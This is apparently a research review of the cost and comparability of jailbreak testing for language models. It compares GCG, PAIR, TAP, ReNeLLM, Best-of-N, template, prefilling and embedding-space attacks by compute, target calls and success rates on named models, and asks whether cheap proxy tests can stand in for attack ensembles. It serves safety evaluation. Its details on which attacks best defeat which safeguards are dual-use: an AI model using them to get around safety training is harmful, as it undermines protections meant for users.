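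The training data for AmpleGCG, a trained generator of suffixes, came from 445 GCG runs, which take about 74 hours at ten minutes each. The generator needs only four seconds per request, so it takes less total time than running GCG on each request after about 448 requests, plus six more for every hour spent training it. HarmBench has only 400 text requests, so a single test of one model would not make up for the preparation time. Reusing the generator on a second version of the model would, provided that its suffixes still worked there.

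The four seconds cover only writing the candidates, not running the target on them or judging its responses. Generating 200 responses of 250 tokens one at a time would take an 8-billion-parameter model about four minutes on an H100. Batching can shorten this considerably. Without it, a tester would save six minutes per request rather than ten, and would need about 750 requests to break even.

The attack by Zhe and colleagues spreads its work in a similar way. It targets merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. Training the attack's classifier takes tens of seconds and merging the stand-in models is almost instant, but the tester also needs fine-tuned models to merge.

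A search can sometimes serve as preparation for later attacks, because the suffix it finds can be reused on new requests without searching again. Sadasivan and colleagues used BEAST to search for one suffix that worked on ten requests at once, then added it to 80 requests not used in the search. The suffix jailbroke Vicuna 7B on 84% of them and Vicuna 13B on 68%. Reuse may work less well on better-protected models, since BEAST had limited success against Llama 2 even with a separate search for every request.

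*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that test suites often add attacks weeks or months after publication, because engineers first have to work out the details of each attack and fit it into existing software. The paper's system uses AI agents to do this work. One agent reads the attack's paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. The agents reimplemented 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each (median 25), and 82% of the runs finished within an hour. Planning took about four minutes and each check about three, so coding took most of the time.

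At that rate, all 30 attacks took about 14 hours, roughly as long as 85 GCG runs. The reimplemented attacks were fairly accurate. Their ASRs averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. Fang and colleagues matched success rates but not speeds, so a reimplemented attack may be faster or slower than the original.

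### The cost of a whole campaign

An extra minute per request matters little if there are ten requests. Large test campaigns multiply it several times over:

total = requests × attacks × models × repeats × (attack time + judging time) + preparation.

When attacks differ in speed, the total time per request is the sum of their individual times. Running each of the 13 attacks in the table once takes 39 minutes per request, so testing a single model on the 200 HarmBench requests would take about 130 hours. The three slowest attacks account for 61% of that time and the five fastest for 6%.

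Testing a dozen versions of a model on 400 requests each with the six attacks that Beyer and colleagues combined would take 2,400 GPU-hours, at half an hour per request. Sending the same requests unmodified would take 80 minutes.

Even attacks with no search become expensive at a large enough scale. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. They collected 11,279 harmful requests and generated one response for each combination. They estimate that one jailbreak on one model takes 60 to 80 hours to generate the responses and another 30 hours to judge them. Their total is

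70 × 14 × (80 + 30) ≈ 107,000 GPU-hours,

or about 4,500 days on a single GPU.

Shukla and colleagues call this purely a rough estimate, and it is best read as an order of magnitude. With 60 hours of generation instead of 80, the total would fall to 88,200 hours. Including the fifteenth model would add 7,700 hours to the original total. The calculation also assigns the same 110 hours to every model, although the largest has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

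The estimate works out at about 35 seconds per response, including 10 for the judge. The total is large only because there are more than 11 million responses. Shukla and colleagues generated one response per prompt and always had the model choose its most likely next token, so that it would respond the same way each time. Sampling five responses to each prompt at a higher temperature would bring the total to more than half a million GPU-hours.

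Using more GPUs shortens a test campaign but doesn't reduce its total cost. A hundred GPUs could finish 107,000 GPU-hours of work in about 45 days, and a thousand could finish it in about four and a half. Either way, the work would cost about $214,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A tester can give every request its own GPU, but the steps within a GCG search must run in order because each starts from the result of the previous one. If a 500-step search takes ten minutes on one GPU, a campaign that uses one GPU per search will take at least ten minutes, however many GPUs are available.

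Batching can also reduce GPU time. Shukla and colleagues allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model generating responses one at a time on an H100 would take about ten seconds to produce one of that length. Their average of about 25 seconds, across models of many sizes, suggests that they generated few responses at a time. If so, a better-optimised run might need far fewer than 107,000 GPU-hours.

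Judging makes up more than a quarter of the estimate, even though Shukla and colleagues took several steps to make it cheaper. They considered using GPT-4.1 as the judge, with worked examples in the prompt and a written reason for each verdict, but estimated that this could cost up to $41,000. GPT-5 mini would have cost about $1,600, but it followed the required output format only 94.1% of the time, and people would have had to read the rest. (They put these cases at 59,000, but 5.9% of their 12 million responses is about 708,000.) They chose Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and limited its verdicts to 32 tokens. It agreed with the reference labels about 94% of the time, compared with almost 98% for GPT-4.1.

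Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared judges on 300 human-labelled responses. The most accurate judge, a group of models that assess each response over several rounds, measured an ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. Llama Guard, a single model trained to classify harmful text, was off by about 8 points but ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the tokens. For their main results, Xu and colleagues used two automated judges and asked computer science students to settle disagreements. The overhead table does not include the students' time.

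A tester who only wants to find an effective jailbreak for a particular model doesn't have to try every jailbreak on every request. Shukla and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their algorithm tries one jailbreak on each request and becomes more likely to pick that jailbreak again if it succeeds. Training on 9,036 requests takes one response per request, or about 88 GPU-hours per model at 35 seconds each. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on the same requests would take about 6,200 GPU-hours. The best version of the attack succeeded on up to 97% of requests, averaged over the 15 models.

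The algorithm saves work by rarely trying jailbreaks that seem to work badly, so it estimates their success rates only roughly. It also can't show which requests would have succeeded with another jailbreak. Shukla and colleagues still needed the results for every combination to measure how close the algorithm came to the best single choice.

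## Experiments that give every attack the same budget

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually keep their results comparable by limiting how much an attack may change the pixels. According to *AdversariaLLM*, text has no natural equivalent, because an attacker can send a model almost anything. Many jailbreak studies therefore run each attack with the settings from its original paper. Fang and colleagues chose to do this when reimplementing 30 attacks, because a shared budget might not match the conditions an attack was designed for. They then plotted ASR against the average number of tokens. PAIR had a high ASR but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario. The plot can't show how PAIR would do on ReNeLLM's budget. Finding that out requires giving both attacks the same budget and recording their successes as they use it up.

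### A limit of 100 target calls

He and colleagues use a protocol called Fair-ASR, which allows every attack the same number of target calls per request and records the ASR after each call. An attack stops at its first success. Refusals count toward the limit, and so do the responses an attack collects while warming up. The calls AutoDAN-Turbo makes to build its library of strategies are therefore counted, whereas Xu and colleagues left that step out of their timings.

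One experiment gave each of 11 black-box attacks up to 100 calls. Three use fixed sets of handwritten templates, one is Best-of-N, and the other seven use an attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write the prompts. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP reached an ASR of 60.5% after 5 calls and Best-of-N reached 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led TAP by 96.0% to 91.5%. With 200 requests, the gap at 5 calls is too large to be sampling error, while the gap at 100 calls is borderline. But the order also reversed on JailbreakBench. The table below gives the average ASR on that benchmark over all five targets. Rainbow Teaming, in the fourth column, keeps a varied archive of prompts and mutates them.

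| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

PAIR's rank changes the most as the number of calls increases. Among the eight attacks that can use all 100 calls, it ranks last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. On the first call, it has no earlier refusal to use in revising its prompt. Best-of-N never uses its failed attempts to revise later ones, but its attack success rate was still rising at 100 calls.

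Some fixed templates did surprisingly well. A single template from CodeAttack, which presents the request as a coding task, succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, more than PAIR or Best-of-N achieved after ten calls. All eight CodeAttack templates together averaged 90.7% over the five targets on HarmBench, and only ReNeLLM did better, at 98.7%. But the eight templates of another attack, DeepInception, averaged 24.1% and never worked on gpt-oss-120b.

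They tested four of the attacks on newer models too, with 100 JailbreakBench requests, up to 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

The earlier tests used a different judge, Llama Guard 4, but this explains little of CodeAttack's decline. On the two gpt-oss models, where He and colleagues used both judges, switching from Llama Guard 4 lowered its ASR by 3 and 6 points. Static disguises have succeeded even less often on more recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six of them on 7,826 harmful requests. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Franco's templates differed from CodeAttack's,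 and an attempt counted as a success only if four of five judges agreed.

To test how much the results depended on the choice of requests, He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shapes, but some attacks were too close to separate. Resampling doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone ran the attacks again. The published HarmBench results, which come in two sets, one for each of two attacker models, give a hint of this. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, yet its ASR on gpt-oss-20b is 92.0% in one set and 85.5% in the other. He and colleagues describe such attacks as identical in both settings, so one figure may be an error. If they instead ran the attack twice, chance alone can move an ASR by more than six points.

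### Calls to the attacker model

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but in these tests its checks could make it rewrite a prompt up to ten times before contacting the target. He and colleagues compared the budgets the attacks needed to reach a given ASR. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request and an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 attacker calls.

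Which attack is cheaper depends on the relative price of the two kinds of call. PAIR writes one prompt per target call, so it should have averaged about 7 target calls as well. On that assumption, the two attacks cost the same when a target call costs

(17.5 − 7.1) / (7.1 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times as much as an attacker call. PAIR is cheaper below that price and ReNeLLM above it. A researcher whose target and attacker are both small open models would save by using PAIR, while someone paying for a large commercial model would probably prefer ReNeLLM. The calculation leaves out the separate model that ReNeLLM uses for its checks, which would raise the break-even price.

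Only three of these attacks reached 90%. ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and 30 attacker calls, Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and 20, and TAP needed the most of both, at 89 and 59.

These figures also depend on the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral 7B, the average ASR of the genetic AutoDAN on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, although most other attacks changed by about five points or less. With Mistral as the attacker and Llama 3.1 70B as the target, PAIR had almost no advantage left, since it and ReNeLLM both needed about 3.8 attacker calls to reach 60%, and ReNeLLM still needed only one target call.

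### Success against total computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOPs instead of target calls. They limit an attack to λ steps and record the risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps, and the average compute used per request up to that point. Plotting risk against compute for increasing values of λ gives a risk-compute curve.

They summarise each curve in two ways. The first, compute to 50% risk (C@0.5), is the average compute at the lowest tested limit where the risk is at least 50%. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests at the first step and on 20 more at the second. Only 60 requests need a second step, so the average compute after two steps is 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 TFLOPs. The risk is then 60%, so C@0.5 is 16 TFLOPs.

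Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the total compute, and it is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. By that definition it should be the average risk, between 0 and 1, but Ehghaghi and colleagues report it as risk per TFLOP. The published values look more like the final ASR divided by the compute. For example, against one version of Tulu 3, GCG ended with an ASR of 52% and had used 521 TFLOPs when it passed 50%, probably at its last step. Dividing 0.52 by 521 gives 0.0010, which is the published efficiency.

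One study ran GCG, PAIR and the template attack JailBroken for up to ten steps on nine models, with ten random seeds. On a tenth model, Qwen3-8B, it tested only suffixes that GCG had found on the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B. Their attack success rate on HarmBench levelled off at 15%.

In runs over 200 requests on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, PAIR and the templates each averaged 9 to 18 seconds per request, and GCG averaged 54 to 180 seconds. At those rates, the HarmBench runs on the nine models took between 360 and 1,080 GPU-hours.

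#### Larger models

GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version (400 TFLOPs, up from 20). The templates needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 TFLOPs, up from 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger model size gives strong protection against GCG but little against low-compute attacks.

Much of this contrast may come from the judge. It has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the target, and its compute counts towards every step. If the judge reads about 500 tokens and the target writes 250, a template step takes about 8.25 TFLOPs on the smaller model and 11.5 on the larger one, including 8 for the judge in each case. The reported totals then correspond to about one step on the smaller model and two on the larger one. Without the judge, the template attack's compute would rise from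 about 0.25 to 7 TFLOPs, or 28-fold. The same calculation for GCG gives a rise of about 30-fold.

This check is rough because the published totals don't all match the formulas. It suggests that if an attacker reads the responses personally, the compute needed for both attacks would rise by similar factors, mostly because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much compute to run. The ASRs after ten steps are better evidence that size helps more against GCG, since GCG's fell from 99% to 73% and the templates' fell only from 99% to 94%. Size alone may not be the cause, since Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training.

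#### Stages of training

Tulu 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released the model after each stage. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench after ten steps, with the compute to 50% risk in brackets.

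| Version | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% (59 TFLOPs) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| SFT | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

The model was hardest to jailbreak after SFT and became easier with further training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial examples and that the rewards in the last stage may have weakened refusals, but they tested neither explanation.

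All three attacks rank the four versions in the same order, although the last two are nearly tied under GCG. A developer deciding which version to release could have run the templates instead of GCG and saved the GPU time.

#### A safety-trained model that GCG breaks more easily

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety, was more resistant to PAIR than the original model but less resistant to GCG. On HarmBench, the extra training lowered PAIR's ASR from 98% to 75% and raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The templates' ASR barely changed, from 86% to 83%. Results on JailbreakBench were almost the same, with PAIR's ASR falling from 96% to 74% and GCG's rising from 28% to 63%.

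A developer would conclude that the training had worked if they tested only with PAIR, but that it had backfired if they tested only with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG produces strings of tokens unlike anything in such data. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model so much more vulnerable. Their GCG search also ran for only ten steps. A full search might succeed on nearly every request to both models, which would eliminate the difference.

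Results also differ widely between types of request, which the average does not show. With the template attack, reaching 50% risk on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Two test sets with different mixtures of requests could therefore give quite different totals for the same model.

### Fitted curves

Wang and colleagues fitted curves of success against FLOPs to the results of four types of attack: optimisation-based search, prompting with self-refinement, sampling, and genetic search. The curve they used is a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form it is

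S(C) = A(1 − e^(−C/k)),

where S is success, C is compute, A is the level at which the curve flattens out, and k sets how quickly it gets there. When C equals k, the attack has reached 63% of its maximum.

In these experiments, prompting attacks tended to achieve more for a given amount of compute than optimisation-based search. To find out why, the researchers started both kinds of attack from the same point and compared their next moves, and the prompting attacks made better progress. Attacks generally succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other harmful requests.

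Boreiko and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests. PRS, a random search that starts from a hand-tuned template, had an average attack success rate of 89%, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. They concluded that searching over tokens works much better than having a language model write the prompts.

The two findings are compatible if prompting attacks make quick progress but level off early. Suppose one attack has A = 0.6 and k = 10 TFLOPs, and another has A = 0.9 and k = 200. After 10 TFLOPs, the first has reached 38% and the second 4%. The second overtakes at about 220 TFLOPs and eventually leads by 30 percentage points. The first attack is therefore better for a small budget, and the second is better for finding as many jailbreaks as possible.

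The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the shape of the curves. Boreiko and colleagues gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2 and let each attack keep its own stopping rule. PRS is also an imperfect example of token search, because part of its success may come from the template.

### Several rankings, one cheap score

An equal-budget experiment can show which of the tested attacks finds the most jailbreaks on a given model within a given budget, but not how an untested attack would do. On gpt-oss-120b, six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model had ASRs of 30.5% or less after 100 calls on HarmBench, while the seventh, ReNeLLM, had 97%. A tester who had tried only the other six, with up to 600 calls per request, might well have thought the model fairly robust.

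Fair-ASR also leaves out attacks that build up to a request over a conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these. Such attacks need more than one limit, because they can use their budget for longer conversations, retries or starting again with a new strategy. When *MT-JailBench* fixed all three, along with the total number of target calls, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially and some lost much of their advantage. Using a different judge on the same responses also changed the measured success rates considerably.

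For replacing slow attacks with a quick test, it matters more whether the ranking of the models changes from one attack to another. A proxy test gives each model one score, so it produces one ranking. If Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is safer than Qwen3-4B under PAIR but less safe under GCG, any proxy that separates the two models must contradict one of those results, however accurate the proxy is.

The newer models He and colleagues tested show the same problem. TAP succeeded most often on GPT-5, ReNeLLM on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Best-of-N on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Best-of-N's success rates were all too low for its ranking of the models to mean much.

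The problem is more serious for some attacks and models than for others. Across the nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested fully, GCG's HarmBench ASRs have a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with those of the templates and 0.71 with those of PAIR. Two of the models are so easy to jailbreak that every attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.82 and 0.38. The choice of requests matters much less. For each attack, the model rankings on HarmBench and JailbreakBench have a correlation of at least 0.96, though the two benchmarks share some requests.

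In the results from Boreiko and colleagues, the success rates of GCG and PRS over ten models have a correlation of only 0.19. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 10% to Llama 3.1 8B, while PRS succeeded on 82% and 97%. Part of the low correlation is noise, because PRS had nearly the same success rate on most of the models, but its 15-point difference between these two Llama models is too large to be noise with 300 requests.

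These correlations limit how good a proxy can be. If the rankings from two attacks have a Spearman correlation of r, no single score can have a correlation higher than

√((1 + r) / 2)

with both of them. (A Spearman correlation is the cosine of the angle between two rankings treated as vectors, and the best compromise lies halfway between them.) For r = 0.38 the limit is 0.83, and for r = 0.19 it is 0.77. A proxy at the limit could still be useful for picking out the weakest models, but it would get some pairs wrong however carefully someone designed it.

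Franco found that a tree search based on TAP and a single persuasive rewording ranked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the same order, with Fable 5 the most robust and Fable 5.1 the least. But the tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while the rewording succeeded 18 times as often. The rewording, which is the quicker test, would therefore have ranked the models correctly but been useless for estimating how much they differed. Franco also used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the gap. The slow PAIR tests of Fable 5.1 were abandoned because they were too expensive.

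A tester can avoid the conflict between rankings by choosing one quantity for the proxy to predict, such as the ASR of an attack ensemble, which counts a request as jailbroken if any of several attacks succeeds. However, including one very strong attack can hide the differences between models. PRS alone succeeded on at least 94% of requests to eight of the ten models that Boreiko and colleagues tested, so if an ensemble included it, the ASRs of those eight models would differ by at most six percentage points.

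## Three cheap tests compared with a six-attack ensemble

In a February 2025 study, Beyer and colleagues measured how well fast proxy tests predict the attack success rate of a six-attack ensemble run with enough compute to represent a determined attacker. The study is the most direct test so far of whether a check that takes seconds can replace one that takes half an hour.

### The ensemble

They attacked 33 open models with 300 requests from AdvBench. Each request had 727 candidates: 250 from GCG, 200 from the suffix generator AmpleGCG, 112 from a collection of human-written templates, 100 from the genetic version of AutoDAN, 40 from BEAST and 25 from PAIR. The whole study used about 7.2 million candidates. The target gave one response to each candidate, always choosing its most likely next token. A request counted as jailbroken if any of its 727 responses was harmful.

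GCG and BEAST usually submit only their final candidate, but Beyer and colleagues also tried the intermediate ones, a change that had made GCG far more successful in Liao and Sun's tests. Other settings were more modest. They ran PAIR for five conversations of five rounds each, or 25 target calls compared with up to 90 by default, and its attacker model was Vicuna 13B, which was already old. GCG produced 250 candidates, which suggests that it ran for 250 steps, half the usual number.

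A response counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged it. Requiring both judges to agree matters much more for the ensemble than for the proxies. If the judges together wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, a model that never complies would have a direct ASR of 0.1% but an ensemble ASR of 52%, assuming independent errors.

The judges' errors may also differ between models. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, including Beyer, argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) that the usual checks on judges don't account for differences in target models' writing styles or for the way attacks distort responses. If the judges misread one model's style more often than another's, part of the ensemble's ranking reflects those errors.

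### GPU time per model

On an H100, the ensemble took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. Direct prompting and prefilling took about one second, and the embedding-space attack about five.

| Test | Seconds per request | One model, 300 requests | 33 models | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1,731 | 144 hours | 4,760 hours | – |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 | 25 minutes | 14 hours | 350-fold |
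| Direct prompting or prefilling | 1 | 5 minutes | 3 hours | 1,700-fold |

The abstract reports a saving of three orders of magnitude, which is right for direct prompting but about three times too high for the embedding-space attack.

The proxies also benefited from batching, but Beyer and colleagues don't state whether they batched the ensemble's responses too. An 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 takes about 1.2 seconds to generate a 250-token response without batching, so 727 responses would take nearly 15 minutes, or half of the ensemble's run time. Batching would avoid most of that, since PAIR is the only one of the six attacks that needs the target's response before it can generate the next candidate. Even if batching halved the ensemble's run time, direct prompting would still be more than 800 times faster.

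### Rankings across model families

The broadest comparison covered models from six families: Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen, Phi-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Beyer and colleagues report both the Spearman correlation and Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of models that the proxy puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.

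| Proxy | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 92% |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | 81% |

(The text of the paper doesn't label the lower two rows. Beyer and colleagues conclude that prefilling was generally the weakest proxy, so the lowest figures are probably its own.)

It is easy to read too much into a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Imagine a test that sorts models correctly into k equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and orders the models within each group at random. With a large number of models, its average Spearman correlation would be

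1 − 1/k²,

which is 0.75 for two groups, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for four. Direct prompting therefore did about as well as a test that puts every model in the right quarter and gets no finer than that. Prefilling was barely better than a split into a weak half and a strong half.

### Which proxy earned which headline figure

According to the abstract, direct prompting and embedding-space attacks predict the ensemble well, with correlations of 0.87 (linear) and 0.94 (rank), but no single test achieved both. The 0.94 belongs to direct prompting, whose linear (Pearson) correlation across families was low. The 0.87 must therefore come from the embedding-space attack, the only other good predictor named in the abstract. Direct prompting is thus enough to rank models, with a 1,700-fold saving, but estimating their attack success rates takes the embedding-space attack, which has a 350-fold saving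 and requires access to the weights.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar result when they compared variants of Llama 3 8B that other developers had tuned for safety, trained against attacks or optimised for capability. Direct prompting ranked the variants at least as well as the other two proxies did. However, several variants had direct ASRs close to zero, and direct prompting had a Pearson correlation of only 0.62, a worse linear fit than either of the other proxies.

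Beyer and colleagues give the figures as 0.86 and 0.97 in the abstract of their paper's ICLR workshop version. The difference in rank correlation is uncertain because, with 24 models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.94 runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.98, and the cross-family comparison may have used fewer models.

A Pearson correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.24). If the models' ensemble ASRs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, forecasts from the fitted line will typically be off by about 15 points. Such forecasts can tell a fragile model from a robust one, but a developer couldn't use them to check whether a change in training had lowered the ASR from 50% to 40%.

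### Why a score near zero can still rank models

Direct ASR was generally below 5%, except on models so vulnerable that the ensemble succeeded on nearly every request. A straight line fits the relationship between direct and ensemble ASR badly, because direct ASR stayed low over most of the range of ensemble ASR and then rose sharply.

A simple model shows where the corner comes from. Suppose that a model complies with a plain request with probability p, and that running the ensemble is worth 100 independent tries at the same odds. The ensemble ASR is then

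1 − (1 − p)^100.

If attacks were repeated tries at fixed odds, direct ASRs of 0.3%, 1%, 2% and 5% would correspond to ensemble ASRs of 26%, 63%, 87% and 99%. The order is the same, but almost all the variation in ensemble ASR falls within the first few percentage points of direct ASR. Real attacks don't have fixed odds, and some requests are much harder than others, so the true curve will be less steep.

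Replacing the line with a curve would fix the poor fit, but direct prompting would still predict ensemble ASR poorly because it measures low compliance rates too imprecisely. If a model complies with 3 requests out of 300, its measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. On the curve above, the ends of that interval correspond to ensemble ASRs of 19% and 95%.

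A test can measure how close a model came to complying instead of counting the times it did. *GRE Score*, by Li, Chen and Ho, builds such a robustness measure from the margin in refusal scores on synthetic text. This margin can distinguish between two models that both refuse every request.

### How many requests direct prompting needs

Beyer and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller sets of requests. The embedding-space attack ranked the models better than direct prompting with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. They attribute this to small samples, which often give robust models a direct ASR of exactly zero and so leave them tied. The embedding-space attack and prefilling both had a better linear fit than direct prompting at every sample size.

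If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n requests is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, that chance is about 60% for 50 requests and about 5% for 300.

A test that produces at least one success may still rank two models in the wrong order. The table adds a second model with a true rate of 2% and gives the chance that direct prompting ranks the two correctly, assuming their results are independent.

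| Requests | No success at 1% | 1% and 2% in the right order | Tied | In the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

Even with 300 requests, a model that complies twice as often as another will tie with it or rank above it one time in five. This should happen somewhat less often in practice, because both models receive the same requests and tend to comply with the same ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists small datasets among the sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

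Testers need more requests as models become more robust. If each request succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p requests, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%. Franco's static disguises worked in 0.04% of attempts against Fable 5. If plain requests worked equally often, a tester would need about 7,500 of them for the same 95% chance.

Finding 3,000 distinct harmful requests is harder than running them, which takes 50 minutes of GPU time at one second each. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the text-only part of HarmBench together contain about 1,000. Sampling several responses to each request would give more data, but from the same narrow set of topics. The judges' false-positive rate also has to be lower than the ASR they are measuring, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make a true ASR of 0.1% look like about 0.2%.

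### Settings for prefilling and embedding-space attacks

Direct prompting has almost nothing to configure. The other two proxies do, and their scores depend on the choices.

For prefilling, Beyer and colleagues used the affirmative opening that AdvBench supplies with each request. *Sockpuppetting* reports that trying three easily written openings, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the ASR by up to 38% over the standard opening. With the three openings combined, the ASR was 22% on Gemma 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3 8B. A model that resists one opening may comply with another, so a prefilling score depends on the phrase used as well as on the model's general robustness. This may partly explain why prefilling ranked models less well.

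With an embedding-space attack, the main choice is how long to run it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, introduced the version that Beyer and colleagues adapted. It appends a few vectors to the request and changes all of them at once at every step:

e ← e − α · sign(∇L),

where e stands for the added vectors, α is the step size and L is a loss like GCG's. There is no limit on how far the vectors may move. The attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds per request, compared with more than 22 minutes for GCG on the same hardware.

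The embedding-space attack also succeeded on 100% of requests against every model, including two trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful content. A proxy that returns 100% for every model can't rank them. Beyer and colleagues evidently ran a weaker version, since their embedding-space scores did vary. They list proxy settings only for direct prompting and prefilling, so another team would have to find a suitable strength by trial and error.

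The number of attack steps might be a better measure than the ASR. Schwinn and colleagues allowed 200 steps for ordinary models and 2,000 for the two with circuit breakers, presumably because those two needed more. If so, recording how many steps each request takes could distinguish between models that all eventually comply, much as the work factor distinguishes between passwords that can all eventually be guessed.

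### How far the correlations extend

Beyer and colleagues caution that their results need checking on other attacks and model sizes. They describe the models as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the list includes Phi-4, with 14 billion, and Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion.

The 33 models are also less varied than one might expect from their number. The appendix lists 24 published models and 12 checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, nine with circuit breakers and three with another method. That makes 36, so the total of 33 probably excludes the last three. With or without those three, at least a quarter of the models started from the same weights, and many of the published ones are related to Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B.

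Models at the extremes can inflate a correlation, as the two weakest models did in Ehghaghi and colleagues' results. In Beyer and colleagues' study, direct ASR generally rose above 5% only on models that the ensemble jailbroke almost every time, and any proxy would identify those. The order of the remaining models depends on direct success counts between 0 and about 15 out of 300 requests, where a difference of two or three can easily be chance. Without a correlation for those models alone, it is hard to know how well direct prompting ranks the models a safety team would consider releasing.

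The proxies and the ensemble also use the same requests and judges. If a judge is too lenient towards one model, it will lower both the proxy and ensemble scores for that model, which makes the proxy look more accurate than it is.

The ensemble may also miss some weaknesses, because all six attacks date from 2023 or 2024 and none of them builds up to a request over a conversation with the target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested an attack that simulates such a conversation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused every request when asked directly, but the attack fully succeeded on 72% of them. Direct prompting would give this model a score of zero, the same as a model on which the attack never worked.

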